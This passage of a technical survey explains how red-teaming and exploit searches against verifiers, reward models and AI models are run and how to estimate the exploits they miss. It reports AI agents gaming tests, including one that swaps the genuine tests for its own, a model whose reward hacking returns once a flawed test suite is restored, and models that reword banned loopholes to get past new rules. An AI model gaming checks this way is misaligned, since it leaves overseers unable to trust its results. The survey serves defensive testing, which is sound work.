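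The loop was less effective on 77 Terminal Bench tasks, which have more varied verifiers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 39 to 17 percent when it worked alone, and from 50 to 39 percent when it followed published exploits.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether it helps to repair the verifier after every exploit, as their full loop does. For comparison, they collected up to 15 successful attacks on an unchanged verifier and then repaired it once. Opus 5, which could read the code, afterwards cheated successfully on 72.5 percent of attempts, compared with 63.1 percent after the full loop. Attacks on an unchanged verifier probably repeat each other, and some exploits are worth trying only after a repair has closed the easier ones. In one task, the verifier ran in a separate environment, but the agent's whole project folder was copied there, so the agent could replace the genuine tests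 with its own. The loop's first repair let only one file through, so later attacks had to use that file.

### Targets that learn

When the target is an AI model, the usual repair is to train it on the attacks that worked. At regular intervals during flow training, Yun and colleagues train the target to refuse the attacks found so far, reset the attacker to its starting state and empty its store of past attempts. They keep all successful attacks in a separate collection. These changes added 6 percent to the training time. Targets trained on the final collection resisted 99.7 percent of the attacks in the comparison, while those trained on attacks from ordinary flow training resisted 91.0 percent and those trained on attacks from a novelty bonus resisted 82.9 percent. These figures are averages over four target models.

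Tava's co-trained defender only delayed the narrowing. By the last rounds, it had learned to prefer refusing in all of its most recent training examples, yet 57 to 65 percent of new attacks still worked. The defender's updates were small, and the attacker continued from where it was instead of restarting. Yun and colleagues' method differs on both points, so comparing the two doesn't show which change matters more.

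OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, and the defenders at the same time. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Training the attacker against a defender that didn't learn also made collapse more likely, and the resulting attacks worked less well on other models. OpenAI gives no figures for either comparison.

Its solution was to train against many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack. An attack that beats one defender may get no reward against the next, so the attacker has to learn each defender's weaknesses. OpenAI trained an early attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks found for each model on the other eight. These attacks often failed to transfer because the attacker had tailored them to their targets.

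Poor transfer is limited evidence of variety, because the attacks would also transfer poorly if the attacker always used one trick per model. OpenAI bases its claim that GPT-Red's attacks vary within a single environment on its researchers' reading of them, and reports no count of strategies or measure of distance between attacks. The published examples include several methods, but readers can't tell how often GPT-Red uses each.

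A target that keeps learning can also forget earlier repairs, and an old exploit would then pay again. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, guard against this with an *auditor*, a classifier that learns to recognise exploits of a reward model. The exploiter's reward, apart from a drift penalty, is

$$R(x, y) + \lambda_A \log A(x, y)$$

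where $R$ is the reward model's score for the response $y$ to the prompt $x$, $\lambda_A$ is a weight and $A$ is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine. At $A = 0.9$ the second term is about $-0.1\lambda_A$, and at $A = 0.01$ it is about $-4.6\lambda_A$, so an exploit loses value as the auditor learns to spot it. The auditor trains partly on stored exploits that it failed to catch earlier, which stops the exploiter from simply returning to them. But the exploiter can also recover its reward by disguising an old exploit.

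### Restarts, other models and other tools

Restarts are the simplest alternative, since they need no mask or repair and can run in parallel, while masked runs must happen in sequence. They help if the exploit a run settles on depends on chance. The hockey agents settled on two patterns by chance, but 20 restarts found no third. A pattern that occurs in 14 percent of runs would appear at least once in 20 runs with 95 percent probability, so each of the other eight strategies probably occurs less often than that. Restarting a masked search can still find more strategies. The two masked hockey experiments found mostly the same ones, but each found at least one that the other missed.

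A different base model helps if the gap comes from the exploiter's tendencies. In the second row of the KernelBench table, the repairs cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 76 to 20 percent and left Opus's at 61 percent. The hacker behind those repairs was also a Gemini model, so it may have found the exploits that Gemini 3.1 Pro would try and missed the ones that Opus tends to use. This is only one task, but a search that uses one family of models for both attack and testing could easily miss such a difference. The overlap between two models' finds can also help estimate what both have missed.

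New tools help if the exploiter lacks information it needs. The KernelBench hacker kept finding exploits for at least eight rounds when it was given the verifier's code, while the same model without the code gave up by round 5. OpenAI gave a prompted attacker a tool for testing attacks on the defender and reading the results. An attacker that used the results to refine its attacks succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts, and the gap widened as the number of tries grew. GPT-Red learned to use the tool to find a secret number by repeatedly narrowing the range.

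A tool can also lead the search toward exploits that ordinary users of the target would never reach. Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding the verifier's code again for the last two of the ten attack rounds, to check that the repaired target also resists an attacker who cannot see the code.

### Repairs that hide an exploit

A search can stop finding an exploit even though the flaw, or the exploiter's ability to use it, remains. In another PRIME branch, the researchers switched the model to rewards from the complete test suite. Its hack rate fell from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent. But when asked about a fixed set of hacks, it recognised and explained them about as often as before. After 80 steps the researchers restored the flawed suite, and the hack rate rose above 25 percent again within 22 steps.

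A patch to a written rule can miss the mechanism behind an exploit. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes an experiment in which models exploited simulated rules on subjects such as drug patents and credit cards, while the system added new restrictions in response. The total number of loopholes kept rising for all 100 rounds. But many restrictions banned only the visible form of an exploit, and later outputs often used the same mechanism in wording that complied with the new rule. Some of the apparent discoveries were therefore old exploits that a better patch would have stopped.

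Running the search again doesn't prove that a repair worked. Fuchs and colleagues point out that two runs find somewhat different strategies, so the second run may miss an exploit by chance. Testing with the old agent isn't conclusive either, because small changes in the goalkeeper's behaviour can make the agent fail even if the weakness is still there. Testers have to imitate the old strategy by hand.

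Tests of code are easier to check. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) recommends running the new test on the exploit, which should fail, and on a known correct solution, which should pass. A test that crashes or gets skipped counts as a failed repair. The preprint advises against letting a model judge whether a test would block an exploit, although its repair experiment covered only eight tasks. Rerunning the same exploit won't reveal a patch that blocks only its exact wording, so a careful check should include some reworded versions.

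### Masks and repairs that block too much

A mask can remove the reward for exploits that nobody has found. In the hockey study, it removes the reward for every goal scored with the same type of shot from the same area as a known exploit, even if the shot beats the goalkeeper for a different reason. Two of the agents shot from almost the same place but skated in from opposite sides. The search kept both strategies only because the agents used different types of shot. If both had used backhands, the second agent would have earned nothing for its goals.

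A smaller circle would block fewer untried exploits but let more copies through, and a larger one would do the opposite. Doubling the radius to 4 metres, an option Fuchs and colleagues mention, would quadruple the blocked area. It would help to log the successes that the mask leaves unrewarded, so that testers can check them for methods the rule wrongly treats as old. When later agents find nothing, it is also worth rerunning the search with a narrower mask before concluding that the target has no exploits left.

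Repairs can also block honest solutions when they are tested against too few of them. In the KernelBench runs, Zhong and colleagues used a fixed reference solution as the solver. That solution never calls the standard function for loading custom graphics code, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking the function along with the exploits. The final verifier then rejected every honest solution by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 until the researchers had the fixer relax two of the verifier's checks.

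A verifier can have a low attack rate because it also rejects honest solutions. In round 5, the verifier stopped all of Gemini's own attacks, but it also rejected all of its honest solutions. With the two checks relaxed, 98 percent of the honest solutions and 61 percent of the attacks passed. From round 8 on, the attacks failed even with the checks relaxed. An attack rate is therefore hard to interpret without the pass rate for honest solutions.

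Using a model as the solver reduces how often fixes reject honest solutions, but doesn't prevent it. On Terminal Bench, where the loop included a model solver, the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76 to 65 percent. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer blocked faked results by comparing the program's calculations with a reference. This check also rejected honest solutions that had changed the formula for legitimate reasons.

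Zeng and colleagues added stricter checks on each patch. A reviewer rejects patches that weaken the tests or change the task, all stored honest solutions must still pass, and a new solver must complete the task from the original instructions. With these checks, the share of honest attempts that passed stayed within about two percentage points of its original level. The checks also made repairs less aggressive. In the version that repaired only once, they raised Opus 5's rate of successful cheating from 72.5 to 83.3 percent and the pass rate of honest solutions from 83.0 to 93.8 percent.

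## Estimating what is left from the search's own record

A search that has stopped finding new exploits may have found them all, or the exploiter may have reached its limits. The record of how often each exploit was found gives some evidence about which is true. If several exploits have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet. Statisticians built estimators on this idea decades ago, and software testers now use them on fuzzers.

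The estimators measure two different quantities. Coverage is the share of the target's exploits that the search has found, and the *missing mass* is the probability that the next attempt hits an exploit the search hasn't seen. After 100 attempts on the toy target with ten loopholes, the exploiter has found 7.8 of them on average, so 22 percent are missing. The missing ones are mostly rare, so the next attempt has only about a 1.9 percent chance of hitting one. Ecologists call the remaining 98.1 percent *sample coverage*, so a search with 98 percent sample coverage may still have missed a fifth of the loopholes.

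### Singletons divided by attempts

The standard estimate of the missing mass came out of I. J. Good and Alan Turing's codebreaking work in the Second World War. If a search has made $n$ independent attempts and found $f_1$ exploits exactly once, the *Good–Turing estimate* is $f_1/n$.

The estimate works because the next attempt should be a discovery about as often as a randomly chosen one of the $n$ past attempts would have been if it had come last. A past attempt would have been a discovery in last place only if no other attempt hit the same exploit. This is true only of the $f_1$ singletons, which are a fraction $f_1/n$ of the attempts.

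The algebra makes this exact. If one attempt hits loophole $i$ with probability $p_i$, the chance of hitting it exactly once in $n$ attempts is $n p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all loopholes and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

The factor $(1-p_i)^{n-1}$ is the chance that loophole $i$ has not appeared in $n-1$ attempts, so the right-hand side is the expected missing mass after $n-1$ attempts. The estimate is slightly too high on average because it describes the search one attempt earlier. You can compute it without knowing the $p_i$ or the number of loopholes.

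The table shows what to expect from 100 attempts on the toy target.

| Loopholes | Chance of each per attempt | Expected number not found | Found exactly once | Found exactly twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.20 and 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.005 | 1.21 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
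| Total | | 2.22 | 1.95 | 1.23 |

The estimated missing mass is $1.95/100$, or 0.0195, and the true average is 0.0193. The denominator is all 100 attempts, including the failures. Dividing by the 47 successes instead would give the chance that the next *success* is new, about 4 percent.

### A lower bound on the number of exploits

The most common estimate of how many types exist is Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao. It also uses the *doubletons*, the $f_2$ exploits that turned up exactly twice. Let $f_0$ be the number that never turned up. The expected values are

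$$\mathbb{E}[f_0] = \sum_i (1-p_i)^n \qquad \mathbb{E}[f_1] = n\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1} \qquad \mathbb{E}[f_2] = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\sum_i p_i^2(1-p_i)^{n-2}$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that $(\sum a_i b_i)^2 \le \sum a_i^2 \sum b_i^2$ for any two lists of numbers. With $a_i = (1-p_i)^{n/2}$ and $b_i = p_i(1-p_i)^{n/2-1}$, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[f_0] \;\ge\; \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]^2}{2\,\mathbb{E}[f_2]}$$

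The factor $(n-1)/n$ is close to 1, so people usually drop it. If $S$ is the number of types found, the estimated total is

$$\hat{S} = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

On the toy target this comes to $7.8 + 1.95^2/(2 \times 1.23)$, or about 9.3. The estimated coverage is then 83 percent, compared with a true coverage of 78 percent. The two sides of the inequality are equal only when all the exploits are equally likely. The estimated total falls further below the true total as the exploits' probabilities become more unequal.

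Both estimates would barely change if there were a thousand more loopholes, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being found per attempt. Software testers have raised the same objection about programs. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) concedes that anyone can write a program with a branch that almost no input reaches, but replies that typical programs don't have such branches. This reply may be weaker for reward functions and AI models, since a stronger optimizer can find loopholes in them that a weaker one practically never hits.

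### How far one run can be off

Suppose a run of 100 attempts has 53 failures and hits eight loopholes 21, 9, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times. With two singletons and one doubleton, the estimated missing mass is 2 percent and the estimated total is 10 loopholes, which happens to be right. If a single attempt had hit one of the singletons instead of the most frequently hit loophole, the estimates would drop to 1 percent and 8.25.

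Over many such runs, the Good–Turing estimate typically differs from the true missing mass by about 2 percentage points, which is as large as the missing mass itself. The error can be larger on other targets. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) puts the largest possible mean-squared error after $n$ attempts at about $0.608/n$, so the typical error can be as high as 7.8 percentage points after 100 attempts and 0.8 points after 10,000.

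Roughly one run in ten on the toy target has no singletons, so its estimated missing mass is zero. These runs missed about three loopholes on average, and their true missing mass averages 2.8 percent, above the average for all runs. A rare loophole that wasn't found exactly once usually wasn't found at all, so a run without singletons has often missed the rare loopholes.

Collapse makes this much worse. Suppose a collapsed exploiter succeeds on all 100 attempts, 97 times through loophole 1 and 3 times through loophole 2. There are no singletons, so the estimated missing mass is zero. There are no doubletons either, so Chao1 needs a variant that Böhme gives for this case, $S + f_1(f_1-1)/2$, which equals 2. Both estimates suggest that the search is finished, although eight of the ten loopholes have not been found.

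The missing-mass estimate may be close to correct here. If the exploiter has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of using any of the other eight loopholes, its next attempt will almost certainly repeat an exploit it has already found. But the estimate of the total number of loopholes is misleading, because the 100 successes contain no evidence of the other eight.

The rule for telling exploits apart also changes the estimates. The six sorting-program exploits counted earlier give a different answer under each rule, if we treat them as six independent successes:

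| Rule | Sizes of the groups | Types found | Estimated total | Estimated chance that the next success is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different wording | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 21 | 100% |
| Embedding distance | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 5 | 33% |
| Taxonomy | 3, 3 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| Root cause | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 7 | 50% |
| Same repair | 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 17% |

Six successes are far too few for a real estimate, but the same pattern holds for large samples. Counting each different wording as a separate exploit makes nearly every success a singleton, so the search never appears to finish. A coarse taxonomy soon leaves no singletons, so the search appears to finish early.

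### Fuzzing as a survey of species

Ecologists can estimate how many insect species a survey missed from the insects it caught. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the same statistics to fuzzing. Each test input corresponds to a caught insect, and its species is whatever the tester wants to count, such as the path the input takes through the program. Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare species already found hold almost all the information about those still undiscovered.

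His example is a week-long run of AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on the image-processing library libjpeg-turbo. The totals for 12 and 24 hours follow from his counts and percentages.

| | 12 hours | 24 hours | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million | 973 million |
| Routes found | 4,944 | About 5,090 | 5,392 |
| Singletons | 447 | 95 | – |
| Doubletons | 70 | 42 | – |
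| Estimated missing mass | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million | – |
| Estimated total routes | About 6,370 | About 5,200 | 5,408 |
| Estimated share found | 77.6% | 97.9% | 99.7% |

Without these estimates, a tester would see little more than the number of routes found and the time since the last new one. That time is a poor guide, because the discovery probability Böhme calculated from it jumped by as much as four orders of magnitude in the first day, while the Good–Turing estimate changed smoothly.

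The estimated totals were less accurate. The 12-hour estimate was 18 percent above the figure for the full week. The 24-hour estimate was about 5,200, but the fuzzer went on to find 5,392. A tester who saw an estimate of 97.9 percent on the first day had found no more than about 95 percent of the total.

### Searchers that adapt

The derivations assume that every attempt has the same chances. AFL breaks this assumption because it keeps inputs that reach new code and makes further inputs from them, so one discovery leads to others. Ten minutes into the same library's test, the fuzzer had run 70.5 percent of the program's statements. Böhme's formula predicted that it would reach 71.7 percent in five more minutes, but it reached 83.3 percent. He attributes the jump to AFL's adaptation. In tests on six programs totaling 8.2 months of computing time, he still found that the errors were reasonably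 small and shrank as the number of inputs grew.

His later work is less optimistic. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for fuzzers without feedback systematically and substantially underestimate the risk for fuzzers that use it. They attribute this to *adaptive bias*, meaning that the chance of finding a particular error rises during the run. A tester who stops when the estimate falls below the allowed risk might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach that level. They proposed two new classes of estimator to correct for this bias.

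Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, define the bias after $n$ inputs by comparing a fuzzer that uses feedback with one that doesn't:

$$\Gamma(n) = \big[S_G(n+1) - S_G(n)\big] - \big[S_B(n+1) - S_B(n)\big]$$

$S_G$ and $S_B$ are the numbers of species that the two have found. The researchers plan to test a proposal that the bias is negligible once there are as many doubletons as singletons. If all species are equally likely, a theorem guarantees that from then on there are no more undiscovered species than singletons. Their report is a registered plan, published before the results.

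On the toy target, the expected numbers of singletons and doubletons become equal after about 275 attempts. At that point there are an average of 1.1 singletons and 0.6 undiscovered loopholes, so the guarantee holds even though the chances are unequal. But the collapsed exploiter also meets the criterion, because it has zero singletons and zero doubletons.

An exploiter with a novelty bonus or an archive moves toward untried exploits, as AFL does, so its past record probably understates its chance of a discovery. An exploiter that trains only on success moves away from them. Suppose the toy exploiter finds eight loopholes in 100 attempts, two of them singletons, then collapses and spends 900 more attempts on loophole 1. The estimated missing mass over all 1,000 attempts is 0.2 percent. The collapsed exploiter's real chance of a discovery may be even lower, while a restart from the original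 model would have about a 2 percent chance on its first attempt.

Searches that close each exploit after finding it need another approach. In the hacker-fixer loop, a repaired exploit can't succeed again, so every exploit found is a singleton, no matter how many remain. A cleaner way to estimate what is left in all these cases is to pause the search, freeze the exploiter and the target, and draw a batch of independent attempts. The estimate applies to the exploiter as it was when frozen.

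Attempts that reveal several types at once cause a different error. $f_1/n$ then estimates the expected *number* of new types in the next attempt, which can exceed 1. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an invented example in which a program's 100th input enters a new region and reaches about a thousand new blocks of code. The singletons jump from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate from 0.04 to 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the attempts that contain at least one singleton. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, the new estimator's median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's, and a tester using Good–Turing would have wasted seven times as long before stopping. The same correction suits exploit searches that count techniques, since one attempt can combine several. PIMiner's prompt injections combine about five each.

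### A bound that holds on average

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply $f_1/n$ to beta testing. They treat each report as a random draw from the user population, so $f_1/n$ estimates the share of users who would encounter an unreported defect. They call this a conservative upper bound because their model makes the most pessimistic assumption about singletons, that they all come from an endless supply of defects too rare to ever appear twice.

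They then simulated a program with 20 defects, each of which affects 5 percent of users.

| Reports | Average estimate | Average true missing mass | Samples in which the estimate was at least as high as the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |

The average estimate is never too low, as the derivation predicts. But with 25 or 50 reports, nearly half the individual samples understate the risk, and a developer has only one sample. The 89 percent in the last row is less reassuring than it looks, because all 20 defects appeared in about 89 percent of the samples of 100 reports, leaving no risk to underestimate. In the other samples, at least one defect with a probability of 5 percent was missing. The estimate could reach 5 percent only if at least five defects had appeared exactly once, which almost never happens with 100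 reports. So the estimate was too low in nearly every sample that missed a defect.

$f_1/n$ is a fair estimate of the missing mass, but in small samples it is about as likely to be too low as too high. A release decision needs an upper limit that holds in, say, 95 percent of samples, so $f_1/n$ is not enough by itself.

### The missing mass belongs to the searcher

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas distinguish their own estimate from Böhme's. Both divide singletons by observations, but a fuzzer's missing mass depends on which inputs the fuzzer tends to generate, and their estimate depends on what users do. A fuzzer may rarely trigger a defect on the sign-in screen that users often encounter.

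Missing mass also differs between exploiters. If one exploiter has found every loophole in the toy target except loophole 9, its missing mass is 0.5 percent. But another exploiter that uses loophole 9 in half its attempts has a 50 percent chance of finding it on its first try. No number of attempts by the first exploiter would reveal this. On KernelBench, an estimate from Gemini 3 Flash's attempts would not have applied to Claude Opus 4.7, which could still cheat after Gemini gave up. An exploiter's estimate also does not apply to a stronger model that a developer later trains on the same reward function.

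Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that defects hidden behind other defects need no separate estimate, because any user who could reach a hidden defect already meets the one in front of it. This holds for users who keep behaving as before, but not for an exploiter that trains again after a repair, because training shifts its attempts to other loopholes.

### Forecasting from near misses

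The estimates so far use only the exploits that succeeded. When the target is a language model, a tester can also learn from failed attempts, because the same prompt may produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a prompt's chance of producing a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They use the highest of these probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment.

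The method converts each probability $p$ to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. A result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that among the top scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed a score falls along a straight line. So if $Q(n)$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds,

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extend the line to larger $n$.

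For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a probability of at least $10^{-4}$ and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-3}$. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. A straight line in $\psi$ means that it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.25 and then 1.69. The forecast is therefore about 0.6 percent for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 2 percent for the worst of 100,000.

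The researchers tested this method on model-written prompts meant to elicit instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all settings for this measure, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the worst case in 34 percent of forecasts, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers also used their method to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap attacker or fewer from an expensive one. It chose correctly 63 percent of the time, or 79 percent when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100. Always making the choice that was more often right would have been correct 54 percent of the time overall.

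Even if each prompt is very unlikely to trigger the behaviour, a large number of prompts can make it likely that at least one will. With 100,000 prompts that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of triggering it, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent.

The forecasts assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt to the model, and their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their tests. The method also forecasts only how often a specified type of failure will happen at scale, so it can't reveal types that nobody thought to measure.

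### When repeated search is enough

If a search keeps running and the designers repair what it finds, will it eventually find everything? Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that it will under certain conditions. Every repair must work, later updates must not undo it, and the chances of discovery must keep adding up. If an unrepaired exploit has at least a chance $q_t$ of discovery and repair in round $t$, whatever happened before, the probability that it survives $n$ rounds is at most

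$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-q_t) \;\le\; \exp\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{n} q_t\right)$$

If the sum grows without limit, the right-hand side goes to zero, and the search finds the exploit with probability 1.

Two examples show why the sum matters. If the chance of finding the exploit in round $t$ is $1/(t+1)$, the chance falls toward zero but its sum over all rounds is infinite. The probability that the exploit is still unfound after $n$ rounds is exactly $1/(n+1)$, so the search eventually finds it. If the chance is instead $1/(t+1)^2$, the sum is finite and the probability that the exploit is still unfound falls only to one half, even if the search never ends.

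Majumdar and Chavan prove only that a sum that grows without bound is enough. This condition is also necessary if each $q_t$ is below 1 and is the actual chance, not just a lower limit on it, because the product then stays above zero whenever the sum is finite.

Mode collapse doesn't always violate this condition. In the softmax equations, the share of loopholes 9 and 10 falls roughly as one over the square root of the training time. The sum of those shares over training grows without limit, so an exploiter that trained forever would keep hitting both loopholes. But real runs end, and an exploiter that hits a loophole once in 1,000 attempts may never hit it before then.

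Teams often use several search methods. If they choose method $k$ with probability $\alpha_k$ for each attempt and it finds the exploit with probability $p_k$, the combined chance per attempt is $\sum_k \alpha_k p_k$. Suppose the main exploiter never finds a certain loophole, and a second one finds it in 2 percent of its own attempts but makes only 1 percent of all attempts. The combined chance is one in 5,000 per attempt. Majumdar and Chavan point out that having a method available is not enough if the team rarely uses it.

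They also calculate how many attempts a good repair saves. With 1,000 attack texts and a search that hits one at random on each attempt, blocking them all takes about 7,500 attempts on average if each repair blocks only the text found. If the texts exploit ten flaws, with 100 texts for each, and each repair closes a flaw, it takes about 29 attempts.

### Turning an estimate into a stopping rule

The simplest rule is to stop the search when the estimated missing mass falls below a threshold set in advance. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, gives an example based on the rate of discovery, which is to stop when a fuzzer covers fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes.

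A team can base the threshold on cost, stopping when finding the next loophole would cost more than that loophole is worth to the team. If the missing mass is $U$, the next discovery takes about $1/U$ attempts. At 50 cents an attempt, finding the next loophole in the toy target costs about \$26 after 100 attempts and about \$290 after 400, when the missing mass has fallen to 0.17 percent.

Böhme's extrapolation formula estimates how many new types a further $m$ attempts would find. Let $\hat{f}_0$ be the estimated number of undiscovered types, which is 1.55 for the toy target after 100 attempts. The formula assumes that each of these types has the same chance $r = f_1/(f_1 + n\hat{f}_0)$ of being found per attempt. The expected number still undiscovered after $m$ more attempts is then $\hat{f}_0(1-r)^m$, and the rest are new finds. For the next 100 attempts, the formula predicts 1.1 new loopholes,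 and the true average is 1.2. A companion formula predicts a missing mass of 0.55 percent after those attempts, but the true value is 0.71 percent. Ecologists advise against extrapolating beyond twice the original sample, and predictions from adaptive searches are even less reliable.

If the search has found no exploits at all, $f_1/n$ is zero and no longer useful. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives $p \approx -\ln(0.05)/n$, or about

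$$p \le \frac{3}{n}$$

with 95 percent confidence. This is the *rule of three*. One hundred failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 3 percent, and getting the limit down to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 failures. The same reasoning applies to finding every exploit. Majumdar and Chavan show that $\ln(N/\delta)/\epsilon$ rounds find and repair all $N$ exploits with probability at least $1-\delta$, if each has at least a chance $\epsilon$ per round. One exploit with a chance of 0.005 takes about 600 attempts for 95 percent confidence, as the rule of three predicts, and ten such exploits take about 1,060.

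The rule is inaccurate for very small samples, but the exact calculation is easy. The hacker-fixer loop ends after three failures in a row. An attacker that succeeds on 63 percent of attempts would fail three independent attempts about 5 percent of the time, since $0.37^3$ is about 0.05. This is only a rough guide because each of the loop's attempts learns from the last, but three failures are still weak evidence that a verifier is secure.

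The rule of three also gives an upper limit on the missing mass. The team fixes its list of exploits halfway through a run, freezes the exploiter, and counts how many attempts in the second half find an exploit not on the list. If none of the $m$ attempts do, the missing mass is at most $3/m$ with 95 percent confidence. The collapsed exploiter had no singletons, so its estimated missing mass was zero, but its last 50 attempts only support a limit of 6 percent.

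When a search finds no exploits, Böhme also suggests sorting its failed attempts into types of behaviour and treating an exploit as one more type. If four types each appeared exactly once in 1,000 failed attempts, the chance that the next attempt shows a new type is about 0.4 percent, and the chance that it is an exploit is no higher. This bound holds on average, with the same uncertainty as any Good–Turing estimate.

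The threshold should also depend on how the designers will use the target. Suppose they plan to train a model on a reward function for a million attempts and want fewer than one expected hit on an unknown loophole. Even if the model behaves exactly like the exploiter, the missing mass must be below one in a million, which by the rule of three requires three million attempts without a discovery. On the toy target, if the search stopped after 100 attempts, that training run would include about 19,000 hits on unseen loopholes, not counting any increase caused by training.

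All these rules depend on the verifier or judge that decides what counts as an exploit, and Böhme points out that the guarantees cover only errors the checking program can recognise. The guarantees also apply only to the exploiter that made the attempts, so once its estimate falls below the threshold, a team usually learns more by switching to a different exploiter than by continuing with the same one.

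## Checking coverage with planted flaws and independent searchers

The record of a single search doesn't show exploits that the exploiter never hit. To check for them, a team needs outside information, either from a different searcher or from flaws it already knows are in the target.

### Estimating a total from the overlap

Ecologists use *capture-recapture* to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that software engineers have borrowed the method for code inspection, to estimate the number of defects from the overlap between independent inspectors' finds. In exploit search, the flaws found by the first searcher correspond to the marked fish.

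Suppose one search finds $n_1$ exploits, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ exploits are on both lists. Let $N$ be the unknown total. If the second search is equally likely to find an exploit whether or not the first one found it, then the first search's share of the second list should be about the same as its share of all exploits:

$$\frac{m}{n_2} \approx \frac{n_1}{N} \quad\text{so}\quad \hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

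This is the *Lincoln–Petersen estimate*. If the searches find 30 and 20 exploits with 12 in common, the first search has found 60 percent of the second list, so it has probably found about 60 percent of all the exploits. That puts the estimated total at 50. The two searches together found $30 + 20 - 12 = 38$, or 76 percent of that total.

The estimate is imprecise when the overlap is small. A common variant, $(n_1+1)(n_2+1)/(m+1) - 1$, avoids dividing by zero when the lists have no entries in common. It gives 49 here, with a standard error of about 6. The total could plausibly be from 38, the number already found, to about 62. Coverage could therefore be as low as 61 percent even if every assumption holds.

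The estimate also depends on the rule for deciding which exploits on the two lists are the same. If the rule identified only six of the 12 matches, the estimate would double to 100.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose the target has another 50 exploits that neither searcher would ever try. The two lists stay the same, and so does the estimate of 50, but the true total is 100 and the searches have found 38 percent of it.

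Less extreme differences in difficulty have a similar effect. Let the first search find exploit $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the second with probability $q_i$. The expected counts are $\sum p_i$, $\sum q_i$ and $\sum p_i q_i$. Putting these into the formula gives

$$\hat{N} \approx \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{\mathrm{Cov}(p, q)}{\bar{p}\,\bar{q}}}$$

where $\bar{p}$ and $\bar{q}$ are the averages over all exploits. The covariance is positive when the exploits that are easy for one searcher are also easy for the other, and the estimate is then too low. It is negative when the searchers have opposite strengths, and the estimate is then too high.

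On the toy target with ten loopholes, two runs of 100 attempts by the same exploiter find 7.8 loopholes each on average and share 6.6, which gives an estimated total of 9.2. Together the runs find 9.0, so a team would calculate 98 percent coverage when the true figure is 90 percent. If the second run instead used a different exploiter with the same ten chances in reverse order, the runs would share only 5.6 loopholes and the estimate would be 10.8.

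Opposite strengths are probably less common, because almost everyone finds crude flaws easier to notice than subtle ones. AI exploiters also learn from much of the same text. A team should therefore usually treat the Lincoln–Petersen estimate as a low guess at the total.

### Five agents searching the same 13 apps

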